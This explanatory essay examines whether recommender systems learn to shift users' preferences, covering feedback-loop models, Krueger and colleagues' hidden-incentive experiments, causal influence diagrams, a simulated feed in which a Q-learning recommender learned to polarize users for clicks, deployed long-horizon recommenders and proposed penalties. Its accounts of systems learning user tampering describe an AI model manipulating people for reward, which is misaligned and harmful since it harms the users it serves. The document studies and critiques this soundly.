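This may also explain why X's ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, even though the earlier Twitter audit found that ranking promotes hostile tweets. Suppose ordinary ranking adds hostile content equal to 20% of what people usually see. If warmth changes in proportion, the effect would be about 0.20 ÷ 0.91 × 2.11, or half a degree, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment that compared 1,206 people.

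This evidence supports blaming engagement ranking for some harm, although the harm is small for any one user. Recommenders with better objectives also change their users. The prosocial rankers work in the same way as the harmful one, by changing what people read until some of them feel differently, and a 2-degree increase in warmth towards the other party is as large an effect as a 2-degree decrease.

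As with any induced preference shift, how the effect is described also depends on which feed is the baseline. Piccardi and colleagues measured a warming relative to X's usual ranking, but the same result could equally be described as a cooling caused by that ranking, relative to a feed with few hostile posts.

Everyone in the re-ranking experiments had a feed, so none of the experiments measured the part of the effect that comes from the channel. They show that the channel can have effects in either direction, and that whoever sets the ranking criterion has some influence over which one.

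Replacing engagement with a prosocial goal may make the aim claim harder to defend. X's ranker selects posts for the responses they are likely to get within minutes. Stray and colleagues' bridging rankers scored only the text of the posts, without predicting anything about the reader, so the software on its own looks closer to Karnofsky's tool. But the researchers chose those scores because they hoped to change how readers feel about their political opponents, and they judged the rankers partly by whether those feelings changed.

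## How could a recommender come to change its users without being told to?

Unlike the researchers behind the prosocial rankers, a company that ranks for clicks usually isn't trying to change its users, but its recommender could still change their tastes in two ways. It could keep showing people what they already like, which might strengthen those tastes as a side effect. Or, if its training counts later clicks as well as immediate ones, it could learn to change people's tastes in ways that lead to more clicks later.

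Researchers have studied both possibilities mostly with equations and simulated users. These methods can show what a recommender would do if people responded to content in a certain way, but not whether people do respond that way.

### Feedback without planning

Suppose a music app offers only jazz and pop, and a listener's taste for jazz is 0.55 on a scale from 0 (wants only pop) to 1 (wants only jazz). Whatever the app shows moves this taste a tenth of the way towards it:

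new taste = old taste + 0.1 × (share of jazz shown − old taste)

A myopic recommender shows only jazz, because this listener is slightly more likely to click on it. The listener's taste for jazz rises to 0.595, 0.636 and 0.672 over the first three steps, and reaches 0.84 after ten. An even mix of jazz and pop would have lowered it to 0.545 after one step and 0.536 after three. Three steps of the recommender therefore induce a preference shift of about 0.14 relative to an even mix.

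A second listener, who starts at 0.45, sees only pop and ends at 0.16 after ten steps. The gap between the two listeners has grown from 0.10 to 0.69. But the recommender would have made the same choices if their tastes had been fixed, so it didn't select any song for its effect on taste.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when loops like this run to an extreme. They distinguish the filter bubble, in which a recommender narrows what it shows, from the echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest. To isolate the second effect, they consider a user who sees the same item over and over. If the user's interest in it is now μ, then in a simple version of their model the next value is

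(1 + k)μ + b

With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on without limit. With k = −0.1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and continues toward zero, as interest in a song might when someone hears it too often. Jiang and colleagues call a loop degenerate if the user's interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started. On a scale with end points, they also count a loop as degenerate if the interest keeps approaching one of the ends, so the jazz example is degenerate too.

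They then simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at a time. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five items changed those interests much faster than one that picked items at random. Two recommenders that learned by trial and error fell in between. A recommender that picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click changed the user's interests fastest, and this strategy also gets the most clicks in the long run.

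Adding random errors to the recommender that knew the user's interests made those interests change faster, because the errors led it to recommend items whose appeal grew more quickly. So a less accurate recommender doesn't necessarily change people less.

Interests drifted even with the random recommender. This was unavoidable, because Jiang and colleagues chose a rule under which interest in any item reaches an extreme if the user sees it often enough. The simulation is evidence about which recommenders speed up the drift, but not about whether real interests behave this way. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody can observe a user's interests directly, so testing the rule would require a good substitute measure.

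### Ratings that rise by themselves

In the jazz example, showing the listener anything makes them like it more. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume instead that people's preferences move towards things they like and away from things they dislike.

They represent a user's preferences as an arrow of length 1, and each item as another arrow. The directions stand for attributes such as genre and theme. The user's rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each item, the user's arrow p changes to

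p + η × rating × q

where q is the item's arrow and η sets how easily the user changes. The model then rescales the result to length 1.

If a recommender keeps showing one item that the user likes at least a little, the tangent of the angle between the user and the item is divided by 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60° away from the item rates it 0.5. After ten showings the angle is 34° and the rating is 0.83, and after twenty the angle is 14° and the rating is 0.97.

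A recommender can therefore earn high ratings with very little information about the user. Once it has an item that the user mildly likes, recommending that item is enough to make the ratings rise. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long the recommendations continue. If recommendations can change users this way, a company can't tell from rising ratings alone whether its recommendations have improved or its users have changed.

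If each user keeps getting the item closest to their initial preferences, users who started near the same item all converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety "mode collapse". It differs from polarization, in which a whole population splits into opposing camps. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues, which found that polarization can happen even if everybody sees the same randomly chosen content. People who start out slightly in favour of the content move towards it, and those slightly against it move away. So in this model, showing people content is enough to polarize them, even without personalization or a ranking objective.

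Both results depend on the assumption that liking something leads a user to like it more. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push preferences the other way, but their model doesn't include boredom.

### A loop that runs through other people

Feedback can also change what people choose without changing their tastes. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) modelled a news site that ranks stories by popularity, then tested the model on people.

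In a first experiment, 432 Americans chose stories from randomly ordered lists and said whether they would like or share them. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views said they would, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. Participants preferred stories from their own political side. Each place up the list also made a story 9% more likely to be clicked, so a story in first place was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the same story in tenth.

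In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each participant's choices affected the list that later participants saw. One kind of list gave a story one point for every click, whoever made it. The other kind counted only clicks from readers on the same side, and gave a story 101 points instead of one if the reader also said they would like or share it.

With the second kind of list, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme stories from their own side about 20% more, mostly in place of centrist news. Each person saw only one list per topic, so their tastes had no time to change. Readers with strong views had pushed certain stories up the list, and milder readers on the same side then clicked on them more often.

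This experiment used real people, so its results don't depend on an assumed rule for how users respond. But it measured clicks, not attitudes. The researchers ran only three lists per topic for each kind of ranking, which is too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. The ratio of 101 to 1 is also much steeper than in the weights X has published. The two kinds of list differed in both personalization and the reward for liking and sharing, so only the simulations can separate these effects, and there personalization had the larger effect on polarization.

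### Adding planning

None of these loops requires a recommender that looks ahead. If it does look ahead, changing the user can become a way to earn more. Suppose a recommender has two steps with a user and can choose between two kinds of content:

| | Expected clicks at step 1 | Expected clicks at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral content | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Content that shifts the user's taste | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

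A myopic recommender counts only the first step, so it chooses neutral content, which scores 0.5, over content that shifts taste, which scores 0.4. A long-horizon recommender that counts both steps equally chooses the content that shifts taste, because it totals 1.2 and neutral content totals 1.0. If the recommender discounts the second step by a factor γ, it makes this choice whenever 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, or when γ is above 1/3.

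The software can learn this without any concept of taste, because it only has to detect, across many users, that one sequence of recommendations gets more clicks than another.

If the user's taste couldn't change, the second option would get 0.4 clicks at both steps, or 0.8 in total, and the long-horizon recommender would choose neutral content. It therefore chooses the second option because of its effect on the user. The jazz recommender would have shown jazz even if the user's taste couldn't change.

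### How the incentive can return to a myopic learner

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a recommender only on immediate rewards does not always keep it from learning to change its users.

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better or by changing them so they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. The data can change because individual users' interests change or because some users leave and others come more often. Such a shift isn't always bad. A collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

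A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method gives the recommender no way to pick it up, as when it learns only from the current click. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

They built two very simple environments, called unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on software. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

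| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to cause a change that brings more reward later, which a myopic learner shouldn't do. A learner therefore passes the test by defecting, which is unusual for a prisoner's dilemma.

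Learners trained only on the current reward nearly always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second layer of training that adjusts the first. This loop used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

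With large populations, learners now often cooperated, even though each one still trained only on its current reward. The outer loop selected learners by their reward in the last round of each interval. A learner that had been cooperating for a while scored 0 in that round, while one that had been defecting scored −0.5, so the loop kept and copied the cooperators.

The same thing happened even when selection followed every round, so that the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so it tends to get its reward from the better row of the table.

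An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. This failure occurred only when the researchers fixed the starting state and gave the algorithm one made-up record of a bad result from defecting.

In the other unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest error in the current round. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its error rises slightly in that round, but the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training again passed the test, and population-based training often failed.

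### Swapping users between learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment then moves on, so another learner gets the benefit. Swapping reduced cooperation to near its original level in most versions of the unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations.

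The remedy, context swapping, didn't work on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always increased their interest in that type, and users came back more often if the articles suited them. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping failed because the copies of the site diverged, so the best recommendation in one could be wrong in the next. It mainly slowed learning in the recommenders without an outer loop.

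On this site, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was still visiting. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

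Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the users' shift into the environment. They found that the outer loop increased this shift, although they measured success throughout by the accuracy of the predictions.

This makes it less reassuring that a recommender is myopic rather than long-horizon. The automated search that tunes Instagram's weights, for example, is a kind of outer loop. If certain weights changed users in a way that raised the company's metrics, the search could favour those weights for that reason. This is less likely than in the experiments because a search over a few weights has less control than population-based training, which copies entire learners, and because a short live test would miss a change that takes months.

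### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Simulations can reveal an incentive after training. A designer who wants to find it beforehand can draw a causal influence diagram, which uses squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for other relevant factors. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dashed arrows show what information the system has when it makes a decision.

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a diagram that contains only a recommender's records, recommendations and rewards, then explain why it is incomplete. Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The platform's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for interests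 that the records don't capture. Because reading can change people's interests, it also needs an arrow to that circle from earlier recommendations. This creates a path:

recommendation → user's interests → later responses → reward

A recommender may influence a user's interests as a means of getting more reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. It requires that the recommender's decision can affect some variable, here the user's interests, and that this variable can affect the reward.

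A path in the diagram shows only that this is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if influencing the user's interests would also raise the expected reward. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on interests. By this test, the long-horizon recommender in the two-step example exploits user tampering and the jazz recommender doesn't, though both change their users.

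Safety researchers had already proposed several remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't work for recommenders. A recommender's reward function stays intact, since a click still counts as a click, and the user is part of the environment the system acts in. Most of the remedies also require that the user's hidden interests not affect the records the system learns from, but a recommender needs that link to learn anything useful.

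What a diagram shows also depends on which variables it includes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the lack of an incentive to influence one variable means little if another variable can stand in for it. For example, a recommender might have no incentive to change a viewer's opinions but a strong one to make the viewer angry, and the videos that cause anger could also change opinions.

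Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of the clicks the user actually makes. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing those opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that this may not fully work, because companies usually build such models from records of past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. On one plausible reading, the system is therefore still influencing people in a goal-directed way.

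Even if this method removed the incentive to change users, the feedback loop would remain. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) used another method to remove the incentive from recommenders on a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly. In that simulation, people's tastes change faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender often shows them their favourite topic, whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

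### A simulated feed that learned to polarize

To find out whether an algorithm would actually learn user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small political news feed. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the session is worth almost as much as one at the start. Training used five simulated users, who began with these chances of clicking:

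| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. A right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing posts changes in the same way after seeing a left-wing post, while centrists don't change. The researchers capped both chances at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from one side seemed unrealistic.

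The recommender used Q-learning and didn't know which user it had. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested what it had learned in 10,000 sessions with each user. With the two left-wing users, it typically went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses indicated what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on.
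3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't change the centrist, and mostly showed that user content that suited their initial preferences. It used the same strategies on four new users who weren't in its training, including one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts.

A rough calculation shows why the second phase increases total clicks. Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, and that the recommender has already identified the user as strong-left. Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then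 get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

The recommender polarizes people early and stops well before the end, because polarizing them later would leave too few posts to make up for the lost clicks. If only two posts remained afterwards, showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one would lose 0.3 clicks on that post and gain only 0.08 on the next two.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation with a rule that opposing posts harden users' views, and nothing in the simulation can soften them again. But the recommender learned on its own to identify the user's side, to start with posts that earned less reward, and to switch when that would earn more. Without the polarizing rule, it would gain nothing by showing a strongly left-wing user a long run of right-wing posts, so the strategy meets Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering.

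Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a simpler one, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. The two earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the Q-learning recommender kept arriving at the polarizing strategy over several rounds of retraining, even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. But the simpler recommender also polarizes partisan users, by accident, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could earn as much without changing anyone.

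They chose a basic form of Q-learning because, with enough training, it provably approaches the best strategy, which let them test whether that strategy involves tampering. Commercial systems tend to use versions with neural networks, which lack this guarantee and might never find the best strategy. Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders on simulated users, mainly to test a way of penalizing shifts in users' preferences. These experiments don't establish whether any deployed recommender behaves this way.

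### If people respond differently

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on an experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. But in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, seeing more posts from the other side didn't significantly change polarization, and in Levy's experiment, seeing news from the other side slightly reduced it.

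The strategy the recommender learns depends on how opposing posts affect partisans. Suppose that opposing posts made partisans milder, multiplying the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 0.9 instead of 1.1. Once the recommender had identified this user, its best strategy would be to show left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It would do the same if posts had no effect on anyone, so these recommendations wouldn't count as user tampering.

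Real people may also change in ways that the simulation leaves out. If they came to like whatever they saw most often, as in the jazz example, a long-horizon recommender could get more clicks by giving them a taste for a kind of content it had plenty of. It wouldn't need to polarize them first, but it would learn to do this only if the extra clicks came soon enough to count in its training.

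## Have deployed recommenders learned to change their users?

The best-known claim that deployed recommenders have learned to change their users comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). It discusses social media algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell argues that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show items that people already like to click on, because the algorithm can then pick items that the user will probably click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

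In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that these algorithms will learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a long-term objective. He is more cautious about the consequences, saying only that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

His original claim has four parts:

1. Recommendations can change what users prefer.
2. An algorithm earns more reward from users whose clicks are easier to predict.
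3. Training finds this strategy.
4. This has already happened on real platforms, on a scale that affects politics.

### From influence to a learned strategy

The experiment on X provides some evidence that recommendations can change people, since switching to the ranked feed shifted political attitudes. There is much less evidence about tastes. Russell's claim is about what people want, and readers of his book have objected that an algorithm can also gain clicks just by informing people. Somebody who discovers a YouTube channel will probably click on its later videos, but may have wanted videos like that all along. Others reply that information and preferences are hard to separate, and that it is hard to say which of them people who disagree about abortion differ in.

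A recommender might get more clicks from users who are more predictable. Suppose a viewer wants either politics or comedy on each visit and clicks only if the top video matches. If the viewer wants politics half the time, always recommending politics gets a click on 50% of visits. If the viewer comes to want politics 90% of the time, the same strategy gets a click on 90% of visits. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a viewer who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

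Evidence that political extremity makes people more profitable is indirect. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people with strong political views were more willing than moderates to like or share news stories. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't establish that a moderate who became more extreme would click more or become easier to predict.

Simulations have shown that recommenders can learn through training to change their users. Critics doubt that this would happen on a real platform, because one recommendation has only a small effect on later behaviour compared with the noise in the data and the value of getting a click now.

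Suppose one video raises a user's chance of clicking on each later recommendation from 10% to 10.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, a randomized comparison would need about 1.4 million people in each group to detect this increase reliably from one later recommendation per person. Large platforms have that many users, so noise alone doesn't rule the strategy out. But the algorithm would have to separate this video's effect from those of millions of others.

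Whether the effect is worth pursuing depends on the discount factor γ. If the user keeps watching indefinitely, all later recommendations together count for

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

times as much as the current one. With γ = 0.75 this is 3, so the gain of 0.1 percentage points on every later recommendation is worth 0.3 points now. The recommender would reject the video if its own chance of a click were 0.4 points below the alternative's. With γ = 0.99 the same gain is worth 9.9 points, and the recommender would show the video.

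Another objection is that changing someone's preferences usually takes long exposure. An algorithm would have to recommend many videos to do it, and the clicks on those videos would probably affect its reward more than any resulting change in preferences. However, people spend many hours on YouTube and often get recommendations about the same few subjects, so such exposure isn't unusual.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

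Kasirzadeh and Evans read Russell's warning as applying to recommenders that use reinforcement learning, because a myopic recommender is not rewarded for later clicks. Several companies have described reinforcement-learning recommenders.

In 2018 Facebook announced that it had spent a year using Horizon, its reinforcement learning software, for purposes that included notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the notification system changed. Facebook had previously filtered notifications by a score that predicted whether a person would click on them or respond to them. The new system chooses whether to send or drop each notification. It receives a reward when the person is active on Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sends.

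Gauci and colleagues say this system optimizes long-term value, but don't give a time span. For notifications to people who run Facebook pages, they used several weeks of training data to capture later responses. Some readers saw Facebook's choice of method as a reason to take Russell's claim more seriously, because simpler algorithms would have been enough to learn from immediate rewards. The paper doesn't show how much of the improvement came from optimizing long-term value.

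In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of the many programs at YouTube that pick candidate videos for a separate model to rank. This is the switch to REINFORCE that Gwern cited. A recommendation gets credit for the user's activity over 4–10 hours. It gets more credit if it leads someone to watch videos all evening, but no extra credit if it gives them an interest that lasts until next month. Chen and colleagues used the same reward for both groups in each live test, so their results don't measure the effect of optimizing over a longer period.

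A second YouTube team did make that comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-week test of a method called SlateQ on the YouTube homepage. The team replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over the coming days, and kept the inputs and the neural network's design the same. The system estimates how much engagement would follow a video if recommendations then continued as before, so it doesn't plan a whole sequence at once, although repeated retraining can build on each improvement.

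Pinterest has tested a recommender that looks ahead within a single session. In *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the predicted chance that the user will save a video. The discount factor γ is 0.75, so a save ten videos later counts about 6% as much as a save now. The recommender learned by recommending videos to simulated users, whose responses came from Pinterest's existing prediction model. During a simulated session, the description of the user's general interests stayed fixed, and only the record of recent videos and responses changed. The recommender could therefore learn how one video affects the response to the next, but not how it affects a user's lasting interests.

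Another Pinterest team took later behaviour into account without requiring reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes giving recommendations credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with less credit the later they occur. The team also looked for behaviour that predicted which users would go from visiting on at most one day a week to at least three. About 4% of infrequent users made this change and kept it up for two weeks. Deep exploration of related images was one of the best predictors.

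The software's rewards thus end with the session, but the team chose them because they were linked to behaviour over several weeks. If some of these activities make people visit more often, the ranking favours recommendations that cause that change, without having to predict it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking deeper activity to faster return is observational, so the activities may only identify people who were about to visit more anyway.

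The Chinese video company Kuaishou has the most ambitious stated goal, which is to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between a user and the author of a video or live stream. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system with this goal, which Kuaishou used for 20% of users of its short-video feed in late 2024. The paper reports that the system strengthened these relationships. That could mean that people grew fonder of certain authors, or that they found authors they would have liked all along.

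| System | How far ahead rewards count | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | "Long term", with no published length | More activity and meaningful interactions |
| YouTube candidate selection (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | 0.85% more watch time from one improvement to the training method |
| YouTube homepage (Ie and colleagues) | An unpublished number of days | More engagement time per session than with a myopic ranker |
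| Pinterest videos (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | One session | 15.81% more videos watched for at least ten seconds than with a myopic ranker |
| Pinterest feeds, search and notifications (Wang and colleagues) | One session, as a proxy for later visits | Higher engagement and retention |
| Kuaishou short videos | "Lifelong", with no published length | 0.131% more watch time and 0.021% higher weekly retention |

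Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve looking ahead. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that two recent deployments, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to align recommendations with an existing ranking model rather than to increase long-term reward. Their method optimizes over a whole music session, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but they tested it only on logged data.

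Companies have deployed recommenders that learn from later rewards, which makes Russell's mechanism possible in practice. The published horizons are a few hours or a session, too short to directly reward a change in taste that takes months. The systems at Facebook and Kuaishou may have longer horizons, but their published results cover activity and retention, not whether users' preferences changed.

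### Other explanations

Even if a platform's users become more extreme, the recommender may not have learned to make them so, because the content that changes people may also get the most immediate clicks. If the taste-shifting content in the earlier two-step example had got 0.6 clicks at the first step instead of 0.4, a myopic recommender would also have chosen it over the neutral content, which got 0.5.

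In one of the strongest objections to Russell's claim, a reader guessed that training would produce the same recommender even if extreme political content did not make people more predictable, because such content already gets clicks. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter makes this guess more plausible, since a ranking based largely on predicted responses to each tweet selected angrier and more partisan tweets.

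Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering depends only on whether the system would have recommended something different to users whose interests couldn't change. It therefore avoids the question of whether it makes sense to describe a model as changing people "intentionally", which some readers raised.

Users may also look for extreme content themselves. In the experiment with counterfactual bots on YouTube, people watched more partisan content than the bots that followed recommendations. Producers are another possible cause, because they make more of whatever ranks well, as European political parties reportedly did after Facebook's 2018 change. People also report anecdotally that relatives' politics changed after years of watching cable news, which has no personalized ranking.

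A long-horizon recommender can get more engagement without changing anyone's preferences. Ie and colleagues suggest that it could give up some engagement now to learn what a user likes or to leave them more satisfied. Ben Ayed and colleagues argue that myopic recommenders can become repetitive. A recommender that avoids boring people will keep them watching longer even if their tastes stay the same. Higher engagement in tests of long-horizon recommenders is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to change their users.

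### A test that would separate the explanations

A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning new users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months. Both recommenders would choose from the same videos, use the same information and count the same kinds of engagement, so they would differ only in how far ahead they optimized engagement. A third group would get random recommendations. All three groups would draw on the same producers, and random assignment would spread people who seek out extreme content evenly across the groups, so neither the producers nor users' existing tastes could explain a difference between the groups.

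Everyone would then get the same feed, as in Google's treat-then-equalize experiments with advertisements. The videos and their order would have to be identical so that people's viewing histories couldn't affect the feed. Researchers would compare the groups' choices and measure how well a new model could predict them.

| Choices from the identical feed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups choose alike | The recommenders caused no lasting change in taste |
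| The myopic and long-horizon groups choose alike, but differently from the random group | Recommendations changed tastes, but looking ahead added nothing |
| The long-horizon group chooses differently, but doesn't click more and isn't easier to predict | Looking ahead changed tastes as a side effect |
| The long-horizon group clicks more and is easier to predict | The recommender may have learned to change its users, as Russell claims |

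Even the last result would leave some doubt. For example, a long-horizon recommender might show more variety because variety keeps people watching, and some viewers might discover a subject that they then click on constantly. Researchers would also need to check whether the recommender had given up immediate clicks to show the content that changed people, and whether it would still have shown that content if users' tastes couldn't change.

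None of the published results above comes from such a test. Ie and colleagues came closest, because they randomly assigned real users to rankers with different planning horizons. But they reported only engagement during the three-week experiment. They would also have needed to give both groups the same feed afterwards and compare what each group chose.

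## Can a recommender be designed not to shift preferences?

The test described above would find a problem only after people had spent months with the recommender, so designers have to act earlier to prevent unwanted changes. Researchers have proposed penalizing a recommender for shifting preferences, or removing the reward it could earn by doing so. So far they have reported trying these methods only on simulated users. Meanwhile, European law gives people a way to avoid personalized feeds.

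### Penalizing shifts in advance

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, propose estimating how a new recommender would change people before anybody uses it. They start with logs of the lists a platform showed and the items people picked. Their method has four steps:

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network takes a user's history and estimates what the user will want next. A choice model turns each estimate into the chance of each possible pick from the next list. They train the network until these chances match what people picked.
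2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The recommender offers a list, the network predicts a pick, and the software adds both to the user's history as if they had happened. Repeating this produces one possible future for that user. Averaging many such futures shows how a whole population's preferences would probably change.
3. **Measure the distance from "safe shifts".** These are changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust.
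4. **Train the recommender again**, with a penalty for that distance.

Designers can list preference changes that are probably harmless and treat anything far from those as suspect, without having to say which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues suggest two candidates for the list. One is no change from users' initial preferences, and the other is natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur under a random recommender.

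They measure distance by how much a person values what they pick:

distance = sum over picks of (value to the user after this feed − value to the user after a safe shift)

Here are some invented values for the average song that a listener picks from two feeds:

| | By preferences after this feed | By initial preferences | By preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly jazz | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
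| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The jazz feed is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per song away from natural preference shifts and 0.5 away from no change. The mixed feed is 0 away from both. A recommender trained only on engagement would choose the jazz feed. Carroll and colleagues apply their penalty by adding all three scores with equal weight. This gives the jazz feed 1.6 and the mixed feed 1.8, so the penalized recommender would choose the mixed feed.

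This measure can miss some changes. If the jazz feed also put the listener off opera, the distance would stay the same as long as the listener never picked any opera.

### How the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues simulated their users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the method. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. Users drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. They choose most consistently when their preferences are around 80° or 270°, and a recommender can get more engagement from consistent users.

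The researchers then trained four recommenders and scored what users picked in three ways, averaging over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

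Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. The items these users ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, but not as far.

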